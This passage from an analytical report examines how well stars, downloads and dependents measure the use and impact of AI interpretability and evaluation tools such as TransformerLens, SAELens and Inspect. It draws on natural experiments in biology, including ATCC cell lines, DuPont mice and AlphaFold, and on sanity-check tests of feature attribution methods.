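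StarScout's method wouldn't work on downloads because it follows accounts from one repository to another, and PyPI's public records don't identify the person or account behind a download. If Peephole's downloads tripled in a week, an outsider might also not be able to tell whether its owners had run a script or a company had set up its tests badly. None of these studies estimates how many of PyPI's downloads are fake.

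They don't estimate the number of fake dependents either. Creating one requires publishing a repository with a manifest that names the package, which takes more work than a click but is easy to automate. With 101 such repositories, Peephole would pass the threshold for GitHub's "Used by" box. Some sellers may already have suitable accounts. About 15% of the accounts in StarScout's campaigns regularly created repositories and added code to them, and when He and colleagues looked at a sample, some of the repositories seemed artificial.

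Fake dependents are easier to detect than fake downloads because GitHub publicly lists the dependent repositories. An evaluator can open a dozen of Peephole's dependents and see whether they contain experiments or just a manifest and an empty folder.

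## Usage records of interpretability and evaluation tools

TransformerLens has more stars than Inspect, a British government framework for testing AI models, but Inspect has over 40 times as many monthly downloads. Stars and downloads also produce different rankings of other interpretability and evaluation tools. Who uses each tool and where they run it plausibly explains most of these differences.

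### Eight tools and their counts

Four of the tools in the table below are for mechanistic interpretability. Besides TransformerLens, these are SAELens, which trains and analyses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), nnsight, which reads and changes a model's activations, and tuned-lens, which shows how a prediction builds up layer by layer. Captum and SHAP explain the outputs of many kinds of machine-learning models. Inspect runs tests on language models, as does the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI.

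Most of the figures come from sites that copy data from GitHub and the package registries. These include the *nnsight* page on Ecosyste.ms, an open catalogue of software packages, and *SAELens by decoderesearch* on SourcePulse, which follows repositories. DepScope's *transformer_lens* gives weekly downloads, which appear in the table as 30-day equivalents. The other sources are *Package Usage* on the French government site code.gouv.fr, *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai* on Good First Issue, and *inspect-ai* on pepy.tech. A blank cell means there is no dated reading.

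| Tool | Stars | Forks | Downloads in a month | Dependents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 3,400 (Apr 2026) | 557 (Apr 2026) | about 85,000 (Apr 2026) | | GitHub, DepScope |
| SAELens | 1,220 (Feb 2026) | 31 (Jun 2024) | about 78,000 (May 2026) | 2 packages (Jun 2024) | SourcePulse, Ecosyste.ms, DepScope |
| nnsight | 626 (Aug 2025) | 13 (mid-2024) | 2,970 (mid-2024) | 2 packages, 1 repository (mid-2024) | SourcePulse, Ecosyste.ms |
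| tuned-lens | 512 (Aug 2025) | 57 (Aug 2025) | 219 (Jun 2024) | 1 repository (Jun 2024) | Ecosyste.ms |
| Captum | | | 228,803 (Jun 2025) | 51 packages (Jun 2025) | code.gouv.fr |
| SHAP | 18,799 (May 2024) | | | 2 packages, 51 repositories (May 2024) | Ecosyste.ms |
| Inspect | 2,170 (Jun 2026) | 550 (Jun 2026) | 3.7 million (Sep 2026) | | Good First Issue, pepy.tech |
| Evaluation Harness | 9,961 (Sep 2025) | 2,670 (Sep 2025) | | | Ecosyste.ms |

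The download figures are only roughly comparable. Inspect's figure includes continuous integration (CI) traffic, and the sites that report the other figures don't state whether they exclude downloads by mirrors. The figures also date from different times over a span of more than two years, during which some of the tools grew very quickly.

Some of the copied figures are out of date. The French government site listed 228,803 downloads "last month" for Captum in both June 2025 and August 2026, so the number had evidently stopped updating. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* showed 2,593 stars in April 2026, when GitHub showed about 3,400. The gap is about seven months of growth at the 115 new stars a month that SourcePulse reported.

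An error of this kind can affect decisions. DepScope, which describes itself as package intelligence for AI agents, gives each package a health score out of 100. Its *sae-lens* page lists 18,241 weekly downloads for SAELens, a score of 77 and the verdict "safe to use". The machine-readable version of the record shows zero weekly downloads, a score of 67 and a "moderate" risk. The lower score lacks the ten points that SAELens had earned for popularity. A coding agent that consulted this version might avoid the package because of a missing download count.

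### Why the rankings disagree

Inspect has about 1,700 monthly downloads per star, compared with about 64 for SAELens and 25 for TransformerLens. People often run evaluations automatically on fresh machines that reinstall everything, whereas someone exploring a small model may keep one installation for weeks. TransformerLens also appeals to people who are curious about how language models work, who can star it without needing it for a project.

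Frequent releases increase Inspect's downloads further. Its developers published five versions between 24 and 29 June 2025. According to Ecosyste.ms, they had released 128 versions by early September 2025, 17 months after the package first appeared on PyPI. TransformerLens had 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025, according to *transformer-lens* on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi. Inspect had about 90 over roughly the same period.

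SHAP has the most stars in the table, but that doesn't make it the leading tool in AI safety, because people unfamiliar with the field may star it too. According to its package page, SHAP can explain the output of any machine-learning model. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among the members of a team. SHAP treats the prediction as the reward and the model's inputs as the team. Analysts at a bank, for example, could use it to see how much an applicant's income contributed to a credit score.

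Captum has a similarly broad audience. The French government site lists two repositories that depend on it, one for an AI project at the health directorate and one for a text classifier from the national statistics institute. Both are real uses, but neither is research into how advanced AI works internally.

The counts of dependent packages for Captum (51) and SHAP (2) do not show which library other developers rely on more, because they cover different distribution systems. Captum's count covers PyPI, while SHAP's comes from Ecosyste.ms' *anaconda.org "interpretability" keyword*, which covers packages on Anaconda.

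Two packages for the same job can also have similar star counts but very different download counts. SAELens and dictionary-learning both train sparse autoencoders. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* listed SAELens with 313 stars and about 16,800 downloads in the previous month, and dictionary-learning with 253 stars and 194 downloads. By then SAELens had 132 releases on PyPI, while dictionary-learning had only one, from two months earlier. Researchers who used dictionary-learning had probably been copying it directly from GitHub, which PyPI doesn't count as a download. The 87-fold gap in downloads could therefore come largely from how the two teams distributed their code.

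Dependent packages are so rare among these tools that a tool with very few can rank highly. In June 2024, when SAELens had 53 stars, Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* placed it in the top 9.6% of PyPI packages by number of dependent packages, although it had only two. It still had two in April 2025, although its monthly downloads had grown from 2,577 to about 16,800. One would expect this if most users train SAEs in notebooks and experiment scripts and never publish a package of their own.

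A repository may be recorded as depending on a tool without anyone having decided to rely on that tool. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* counts one dependent repository for tuned-lens but lists two. The owner of one of them describes it as a non-functional code sample, and that repository includes tuned-lens only in package lists saved in the folders of individual experiment runs.

Fork counts vary with how people contribute to a project. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_evals* showed 208 forks and 307 stars for Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests. That is 68 forks per 100 stars, compared with about 25 for Inspect itself. People normally fork the collection before adding a test, so a high ratio makes sense for a project with many separate contributions. Forks may therefore be a better indicator than stars of how many people put work into Inspect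 Evals, although some forks will be idle copies.

Attention also comes in bursts. Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* records 14 days on which the Evaluation Harness was on GitHub's list of trending repositories, including four in a row in June 2025. Its place on the list may account for some of the stars it gained on those days.

### How TransformerLens grew

Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote TransformerLens, which he originally called EasyTransformer. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 26 August 2022. The repository now belongs to a separate organisation on GitHub, and Bryce Meyer maintains it.

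The library works through hooks, small functions that run whenever a model reaches a chosen point. They make it fairly easy to do activation patching, a common way to find which parts of a model matter for a task.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A researcher runs the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the activations. She then runs the Colosseum sentence, but at one layer she substitutes the saved activations at the position of the landmark's name. To measure the effect, she subtracts the model's score for Rome from its score for Paris. The difference is 4 for the Eiffel Tower sentence, −3 for the Colosseum sentence and 2.5 after the substitution. The patch has recovered

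(2.5 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5.5 / 7,

or about 79% of the gap. This suggests that the activations at that point carry much of the information about which landmark the sentence mentions. By repeating the experiment at every layer, she can map where the information goes.

TransformerLens supports direct logit attribution, which breaks down a model's final score for a word into contributions from different parts of the model. According to SourcePulse, the library works with more than 50 open models, so a researcher can often repeat an experiment on another model without starting from scratch.

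TransformerLens is also useful for teaching. Students can follow many of its tutorials in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a web browser, and small models run even on an ordinary processor. A course can therefore introduce students to real interpretability experiments without giving everyone an expensive graphics card.

A popular tool such as TransformerLens may still leave many of its users' problems unsolved. The developers of InterpLens, a visual debugger that works with it, say that researchers and students still need hundreds of lines of custom code for each new model. The developers do have an interest in saying this, since they are promoting their own tool.

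In May 2024, TransformerLens had 954 stars and 216 forks. In September, the software security company Snyk listed 1,418 stars, 273 forks and 90 contributors on its page *transformer-lens*. By April 2026, the library had about 3,400 stars and 557 forks, about 3.6 and 2.6 times the May 2024 counts.

The number of forks per 100 stars fell from 23 to 16, possibly because the library had reached a wider audience, including more people who read about interpretability but never change the code. The library may also have improved enough that fewer users needed their own modified copy. The contributor count is harder to inflate casually than the star or fork count, since each contributor has had a change accepted. In September 2024 the library had about one contributor for every 16 stars.

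### From downloads to papers

The roughly 85,000 monthly downloads of TransformerLens come from a much smaller, unknown number of people. Some of them use it for research, and some of that research appears in papers.

Many downloads of TransformerLens may come from people installing SAELens, which requires it. DepScope's weekly figures, taken two weeks apart, are 19,775 downloads for TransformerLens and 18,241 for SAELens. If every download of SAELens had also triggered a download of TransformerLens, SAELens would account for 92% of TransformerLens's downloads. The real share is probably lower, because SAELens has had 239 versions and TransformerLens only 62, so people who upgrade SAELens can often reuse the copy of TransformerLens in their cache. The share could still be large. Those downloads would be real use of TransformerLens, but they would reflect demand for SAEs more than a choice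 between interpretability libraries.

Other software built on TransformerLens appears to contribute much less to its download total. PyPI Stats' *glassbox-mech-interp* describes a package that requires TransformerLens and combines interpretability with EU AI Act compliance checks. It had 820 downloads in a month, equal to about 1% of TransformerLens's total, and 426 of them came in a single week, possibly because mirrors were fetching a new release. SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool by facebookresearch* describes a Meta tool with 1,237 stars that uses TransformerLens to trace how information flows through a language model.

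SAELens, the compliance package, Meta's tool and InterpLens are a small sample, chosen because they appeared in package indexes, so they can't show what a typical dependent looks like. All four are themselves tools, so an evaluator couldn't stop at identifying dependents and would have to look at what people did with each one to find any research results.

SourcePulse says only that several papers have used TransformerLens. To get a better figure, an evaluator could count the papers that cite the library, then read the methods sections of a random sample to estimate how many state that they used it. If 18 of 30 sampled papers had used it, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 42% to 75%. That would be precise enough to distinguish a research tool from one that authors mostly mention in passing. This method would miss researchers who used the library without citing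 it. Finding them would require searching the text and code of papers that don't cite it.

Star counts for code released with papers suggest that little of the attention given to interpretability tools extends to research results. In November 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed just under 100 repositories that their owners had tagged "mechanistic-interpretability", with a median of two stars. About 20 were described as code for a particular paper, and these typically had fewer than ten stars. The code for a sparse-probing paper in TransformerLens's research gallery had 29 stars.

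Of the five repositories with more than 100 stars, two were reading lists, one of which had 381 stars, more than four times as many as the most-starred code for a paper. The code for a spotlight paper at a major conference had one star, and three repositories that described themselves as replications or null results had none. Anyone ranking this field by stars would therefore rarely come across an attempt to check its findings. Some of the replications may have been student exercises, so their lack of stars doesn't prove that researchers undervalue replication.

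The list is convenient but not representative. It depends on owners adding the tag, it omits TransformerLens itself, and Ecosyste.ms had not updated some of the star counts for over a year. It also does not identify which projects used TransformerLens. Still, the pattern is easy to understand, because a library can be useful to thousands of people with different questions, while the code for a paper mainly interests those who want to repeat or extend that experiment.

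### Inspect and its maker

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, created Inspect. The repository dates from 14 November 2023 and the first PyPI release from 3 April 2024. The government announced the tool that spring, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. It's FOSS, a site about open-source software, reported that the institute chose the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code.

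An Inspect evaluation consists mainly of a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that determines how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the results. A solver might just pass the question to the model, or it might let the model use tools over many steps. Some scorers compare the answer with a fixed solution, and others use another model to grade it. Inspect can run model-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code from affecting other systems. It comes with more than 100 ready-made evaluations, and other developers can publish extensions as separate packages.

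Inspect's stars have grown steadily, from 596 in October 2024 to 1,281 in August 2025 and 2,170 in June 2026, but its downloads have been much less steady. According to pepy.tech, version 0.3.207 had 1.5 million downloads over a recent quarter, or 6.2% of Inspect's downloads in that period, which implies a total of about 24 million. Only 3.7 million of these came in the last 30 days, so the two months before must have averaged about 10 million each.

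Inspect's downloads fell by nearly two-thirds within a month, more likely because a few large automated systems shut down or started to cache their packages than because that share of users gave it up. The download figures can't confirm this. An evaluator who used July's downloads would have reported nearly three times as much use as one who used September's.

Version 0.3.207 was also at least four months old by September, because a higher-numbered version had come out on 23 May. Someone who installs Inspect by hand normally gets the newest version, so many of these downloads probably came from projects that had fixed the version in their settings. Fixing the version is good practice when an evaluation has to stay the same across models. If those projects ran on fresh machines, a few careful teams could have produced much of the total.

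In October 2026, PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai* showed 455,800 monthly downloads for Inspect Evals, the companion collection, about an eighth of Inspect's own figure. This PyPI Stats is a newer site than the one described earlier. Many teams may write their own evaluations and need only the framework, or the automated systems may not install the collection. Either way, a download of Inspect is not evidence that somebody ran one of the institute's tests.

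### What a named user adds

Knowing the name of one institution that uses a tool can be more useful than knowing that the tool has a million extra downloads, which could all come from one badly configured server. An evaluator can count named institutions as separate users and ask each one what it uses the tool for, what it used before and whether the tool changed any decision.

On the Evaluation Harness's package page, *lm-eval*, EleutherAI claims that dozens of organisations use the harness internally, including NVIDIA, Cohere, BigScience, BigCode, Nous Research and Mosaic ML. It also reports that the harness is used in hundreds of papers and by Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. A download count would greatly understate the leaderboard's use of the harness, because Hugging Face could install it a few times and use it to score models for a very large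 number of readers.

The harness's developers supply the list themselves, and it could still include organisations that have stopped using the harness. "Used internally" covers both a company that tests every model before release and one engineer who tried the harness for an afternoon. The claim about hundreds of papers would be much stronger with a list of the papers.

Tools that are downloaded constantly can also have almost no records of named use. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* invites users to describe how they have applied each tool, but its entry for Inspect has no use cases. PyPI has served Inspect more than 115 million times. The lack of use cases is poor evidence against adoption, because somebody would have to find the page and volunteer an example. The download count doesn't show how anyone has used the tool.

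A published test report that named Inspect would be much better evidence of impact than the catalogue or the download total. Suppose an institute reported that it had used a particular version of Inspect to test a company's model for dangerous cyber abilities, and that the company had delayed the model's release as a result. Readers would know who used the tool, why they used it and what happened as a result. That use might add only one download to the total, or none if the institute installed Inspect from a mirror.

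### What a shared standard contributes

An evaluation framework can help research by making other people's results comparable, even if it produces no findings of its own. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 100 questions, and it gets 80 right. In 15 of those it writes something like "Paris, France" where the answer key has "Paris". An institute that requires an exact match reports 65%, while one that accepts the longer answers reports 80%. The difference comes only from marking, and it disappears if both institutes use the same scorer.

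EleutherAI makes a similar argument for its harness, claiming that public prompts ensure that results are reproducible and comparable between papers. Public prompts do remove one common reason for results to differ, and they let readers see exactly what the model had to answer. But they can't guarantee matching results, which can also change with the model version, the settings or chance.

A shared framework also saves each institute that wants to test models on risky programming tasks from having to build and check its own sandbox. This saving is hard to see in usage counts, which only record installations of the shared tool.

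The disadvantage of a shared tool is that a mistake in it affects everyone who uses it. If both institutes adopted the exact-match scorer, both would report 65%, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. Having more users might make the mistake easier to discover, since the code is public and some of them will read it. The developers could then correct it for everyone at once, except for teams whose settings keep them on the old version.

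## Natural experiments on whether access to a tool speeds up research

Even a complete list of Peephole's users wouldn't show how much the library sped up their research, because many could have done the same work with another tool. Nobody can observe what they would have done without Peephole. Some of the best evidence on questions like this comes from biology, where access to several research tools changed suddenly for reasons that had little to do with the research.

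### The gain over the next-best tool

Suppose 200 projects use Peephole, and each saves two weeks compared with writing the code from scratch. That looks like 400 weeks saved. But without Peephole, all 200 projects would have used a rival library that saves one and a half weeks. Peephole's counterfactual gain, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is therefore

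200 × (2 − 1.5) = 100 weeks.

The projects would have saved the other 300 weeks anyway by using the rival library. Without that library, Peephole's gain would be the full 400 weeks, even though its users and downloads would be the same.

A tool with few users can save researchers more time than a popular one. If 15 projects use a library for an unusual kind of model that no other tool supports, and each would otherwise have spent ten weeks writing code, the library saves 150 weeks of work. It would probably rank far below Peephole by downloads.

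The calculation assumes that every project would have gone ahead without the tool. If researchers would have abandoned some of them, the gain includes whatever those projects discovered, which might be a great deal or nothing.

### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences measures the change in a group that gained access to a tool and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that didn't. It combines two comparisons that don't reveal the gain on their own. Users may outperform non-users because people who adopt a new tool early were already more productive, and users may produce more after adopting it because the whole field is growing.

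Suppose Peephole adds support for a new family of models, and an evaluator counts interpretability papers on that family and on a similar one that Peephole doesn't support.

| | Papers in the year before | Papers in the year after | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly supported models | 20 | 35 | 15 | 75% |
| Unsupported models | 10 | 14 | 4 | 40% |

The difference in differences is 15 − 4 = 11 papers. But the newly supported models started with twice as many papers as the others, so it may be more sensible to assume that, without the new support, their paper count would have grown by the same percentage. They would then have had 28 papers, and the new support would account for 7 more, an increase of 25%.

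Both answers assume parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed alike if access had stayed the same. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before access changed, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the change. The reason for the change also matters, because if Peephole's owners added the models when they saw that interest was about to rise sharply, the extra papers might have appeared anyway.

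### Cell lines that moved to a central collection

Biologists who want to build on an earlier study often need the same cells. Laboratories used to share them informally, and contamination was common. The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the largest public collection of biological materials, checks the identity of its materials and supplies them to any researcher.

Papers about materials held in a collection such as ATCC attract many citations, but this could be because collections acquire important materials. To separate this selection from the effect of access, Furman and Stern (2010) used three sets of cell lines that moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to their importance in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*. Two sets moved in the early 1980s because the institutes that held them had funding problems, and the third moved in 1994 when the scientist in charge changed jobs.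 The materials came from 108 papers, and Furman and Stern matched each paper with a control, usually the most closely related article in the same journal and year.

The 108 papers had more than three times as many citations as the controls. In a model that separates the effect of the move to ATCC from other differences between the two groups, the papers would have had about twice as many citations as the controls even without the move. The move itself raised citations by 57% to 135%, depending on the model.

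This is close to a counterfactual gain because researchers could already get the materials before the move, so the study compares ATCC with the older ways of sharing cells. That is more informative than comparing it with having no cells.

Citations showed no clear upward trend before the move. Afterwards they were about 40% higher than expected in the first few years and more than 125% higher after ten years. Furman and Stern also considered whether scientists had just switched materials or changed which paper they cited. In that case, citations of closely related papers by the same researchers should have fallen, but they rose. This doesn't rule out a switch away from other laboratories' materials.

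ATCC's catalogue names a paper for each material, so it may have prompted people to cite cells they would previously have used without a citation. That should have affected all kinds of research, but citations from papers covering several subjects rose by more than 150%, while those from single-subject papers fell slightly. This pattern fits better with the idea that reliable cells matter most in complicated projects.

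### Mice that became easier to obtain

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Its agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 made these mice much easier for academics to use. Before the agreements, researchers needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. Afterwards they filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

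*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared papers that introduced these mice with papers that introduced mice the agreements didn't cover, which were made by other methods or carried natural mutations. The agreements affected about 10% of the more than 2,000 papers in the sample. Citations of the affected papers rose significantly relative to the others. Most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited that mouse before, and the citing papers used more keywords that hadn't appeared in earlier papers citing it.

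The effects also matched the barriers the agreements removed. Few laboratories could get Cre-lox mice before the agreements, and these mice gained citations mainly in basic research journals. Laboratories already had Onco mice but needed further licences for applied work, and Onco mice gained citations mainly in applied journals. A general rise in the popularity of engineered mice wouldn't easily explain this difference.

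The final version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found no reduction in the creation of new mice after access became easier, even though people could expect to earn less from them.

New keywords are a reasonable sign that scientists are exploring, but they don't show that the exploration succeeded. If scientists tried using a mouse to study ten new diseases and it proved useless for all of them, it would still have gained many new keywords.

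Cheaper tools can also change who does the research. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* studied how research teams changed after the hacking of Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor sold for video games, suddenly made motion-sensing technology much cheaper. The lower cost reduced the need for motion-sensing specialists and made it easier for specialists from other areas to join teams. An interpretability library might have a similar effect if it let people contribute without knowing how to extract activations. However, the study's outcome is the make-up of teams, and more varied teams may or may not discover more.

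### AlphaFold and research on proteins

A protein's three-dimensional shape helps explain what it does, but finding it by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence. In July 2021 the company released the code and about 365,000 predicted structures.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, Hill and Stein (2026) examined how research changed after AlphaFold's release. Their main comparison used proteins in a large, expert-curated database. About 8% of these already had a structure from an experiment, so a prediction added little, and they served as the control group. AlphaFold provided new information for the rest, which formed the treated group. The control proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the treated proteins,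 so Hill and Stein compared growth rates rather than absolute increases.

| What they measured | What happened after the release |
|---|---|
| Use of AlphaFold predictions as a starting point for solving structures by experiment | By early 2024, more than 50% where no similar protein had been solved, and 10% elsewhere |
| Structures solved by experiment | No noticeable change in the rate |
| Basic research papers on previously unsolved proteins | 16% to 25% more, relative to solved proteins |
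| Early tests of possible drugs on those proteins | No detectable change, but with a wide margin of error |

The percentages for starting points cover only structures solved with a particular X-ray method and whose authors reported a starting point. Even so, adoption was clearly rapid. Experimenters weren't solving many more structures, though, as someone looking only at usage would have expected them to be. AlphaFold may have made difficult structures easier to solve without raising the total. The total might also have fallen without AlphaFold, but this part of the study has no control group to test that.

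The increase in basic research is better evidence of an effect. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, and by 2024 the relative increase had reached 35% to 40%. Papers about previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers about solved ones. The estimated increase fell to between 7% and 17% when Hill and Stein broadened the control group of already solved proteins to include those with only a loosely similar solved relative.

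A relative increase can occur without any additional research. Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones. If they shift ten papers' worth of effort to the unsolved proteins, the totals become 90 and 110. The ratio of unsolved-protein papers to solved-protein papers has risen by 22% (110/90 = 1.22), but the total is still 200. Equal starting totals are plausible because there were far fewer solved proteins, but each had many more papers. The result is therefore good evidence that AlphaFold changed what scientists study, but weaker evidence that they learned more overall.

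Early drug research showed no comparable shift. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure alone may not be enough, because scientists may need to understand what a protein does before they look for drugs that act on it. Any effect may also take longer to appear. Companies also keep many of their tests private, and the data would miss those.

### Why adopters seem to gain more than the field

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, tracked researchers rather than proteins and found a more favorable result. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than structural biology researchers generally, but their publications rose by only 2.5%.

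The study matched researchers with similar histories and adjusted for lasting differences between them. But the researchers chose whether to adopt AlphaFold, and a new grant might lead a laboratory both to adopt it and to solve more structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish strict causal links. They also identify adopters from citations, which they admit probably overstates everyday use.

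The 45% to 49% figure for adopters doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat total that Hill and Stein found. If adopters had previously produced a fifth of all structures and AlphaFold raised their output by 45%, the total would rise by 9%, which could be hard to see in a noisy series. If laboratories that were already about to solve more structures were simply the first to adopt AlphaFold, the adopters' figures would look the same, but the total wouldn't rise at all.

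Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to receive citations from clinical articles, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no significant increase in such citations for the researchers who wrote them. This may be because researchers used AlphaFold in the projects that were already closest to medicine.

People can easily lose these qualifications when they repeat the result. The Innovation Growth Lab carried out the evaluation with Google DeepMind's support, but kept full control of the method and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the analysis suggests AlphaFold users "see an increase of over 40%" in their submissions of novel structures. Most readers would take that to mean that AlphaFold caused the increase.

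### How close the outcomes come to tested findings

The studies of cell lines and mice measured citations. A citation in these fields often means that somebody used the material, so it is better evidence than a download, but the citing paper may still be wrong.

Hill and Stein's count of papers is somewhat stricter, because trained biologists select the papers in the protein database and consider whether each has strong evidence and adds anything new. One paper came from a laboratory that had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold helped the researchers hypothesise that three sperm proteins join together and recognise a protein on the egg. They then tested this with further experiments. The simplest version of the count records this work as eight papers because it concerns eight proteins, while another version gives each protein an eighth of a paper. Neither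 version shows that the hypothesis passed a test, so readers have to learn that from the paper.

Experimental structures come closest to tested findings, because each one is a specific claim about a protein's shape based on physical measurements. But even for these, the number deposited doesn't measure how many answered an important question.

### What a study of an interpretability library would need

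AlphaFold is a machine-learning system, but these studies don't cover the libraries that researchers use to examine or test AI models. An evaluator could apply the same method to a release of Peephole, ideally one that added support for some models by accident. Suppose the owners add support for one popular model, and the new code also works on a dozen obscure models with the same architecture. Nobody chose those dozen models because interest in them was growing, so the evaluator could compare them with equally obscure models that Peephole still doesn't support.

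The library's version history would show when support began. The evaluator would also need a list of papers and public projects for each model, covering several years before and after the release, and a record of which tool each project used. The list needs to include projects that used a rival library, because they show what people can do without Peephole. It should also include abandoned projects, because a tool that lets a researcher discover in two days that an idea doesn't work has saved time, even if no paper results.

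The main difficulty would be the small number of papers. Suppose there are 20 papers in each group before the release, and afterwards 25 on the newly supported models and 20 on the others. The estimated effect is a 25% increase, about as large as AlphaFold's average effect on basic research. But if the counts vary like counts of independent random events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half as many papers to almost three times as many. The evaluator would need around 300 papers in each group before the release for an effect of this size to be statistically significant. Few questions in interpretability have a literature that large, so a study would probably have to combine many releases or several libraries.

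An outage would have a precise date but would usually be too short to affect research. If PyPI went down for two days, people who had already installed Peephole could keep using it. An outage of a hosted tool, which runs on its owners' servers, could at least show how replaceable the tool is. If most users moved to a rival within hours and completed the same experiments, the tool's counterfactual gain would probably be small.

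Assigning access at random would be better than waiting for chance events to create differences in access. If 200 teams applied to use a hosted tool that had room for 100, its owners could pick 100 by lottery and follow all 200, including the teams that never published. A year later, independent researchers could test each team's main finding on new inputs without knowing which teams had been given access. The other teams would be free to use any other tool, so the difference in confirmed findings between the two groups would estimate what this tool added beyond the alternatives.

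## Tests of whether widely used interpretability tools do what they are used for

Researchers can test a tool by giving it a task with a known right answer and comparing it with simpler methods. This is quicker than a lottery for access to the tool, which would take at least a year to produce results. Two popular kinds of interpretability tool, feature attribution and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), have been tested this way, and both have often done worse than their popularity would suggest. Their popularity may still have helped if it led researchers to test them sooner.

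### Progressive and degenerating research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a field that is advancing from one that is merely active. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, he thought scientists work in research programmes with a hard core of laws, which they don't give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they can revise. The revisions are progressive if they predict new, unexpected facts and at least some of those predictions come true. Peter Godfrey-Smith's lecture slides, *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), describe progressive change as extending the programme to apply more broadly or more precisely. If the revisions only explain away failures, the programme is degenerating.

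For SAEs, the hard core might be the idea that a language model represents concepts as directions in its activations, with only a few active at a time. The belt would include beliefs about which type of SAE to train, what data to train it on and how to label the features it finds. When an SAE does badly on a test, researchers can blame the labels and keep the core. That's reasonable if they then predict that better labels will improve the result, and somebody tests that prediction. If they blame the labels, then the data, then the choice of test, and none of the resulting predictions comes true, the programme is degenerating.

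Lakatos judged research programmes, and one tool can serve several of them. But an evaluator can still ask whether people use a tool to make new predictions and whether those predictions survive testing. The evaluator can also ask whether the tool does a stated job better than simpler methods. That question comes more from engineering than from Lakatos, since a theory can make excellent predictions without being useful for anything.

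### Feature attribution and the sanity checks

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. A saliency map does this for the pixels of an image, often by estimating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one. LIME makes many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on them. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs.

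In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that a model's parameters hold everything it has learned from its training data, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation that is useful for debugging. For example, a gradient-based explanation of a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is just the two weights, and changing them from 3 and −1 to 0.2 and 5 changes the explanation. For real networks, the researchers randomised the layers all at once, one at a time, or cumulatively.

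Another test compared explanations of a normal model with those of a model trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog might have the label "teapot". According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such explanation methods, some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Their maps can still look convincing, because a map that traces the edges of a bird seems sensible to a human even if the model did not use those edges.

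Other researchers then redesigned some of the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) includes maps from an existing method, LRP, that still showed the shape of a bird after the parameters in several blocks of the network were randomised. Maps from a modified version of LRP lost most of the shape, as they should. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, was sensitive to randomised parameters. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised.

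By 2025 developers could run the check on their own work, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does with a new image classifier. This line of research is fairly progressive by Lakatos's standard, because the failures led to revised methods whose predicted behaviour researchers then confirmed. But the check is easy to pass, since even a method that produced meaningless patterns would pass if the patterns changed whenever the parameters did.

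*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its scores for that model are the sums of its scores for the other two. The result holds for moderately rich classes of model, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

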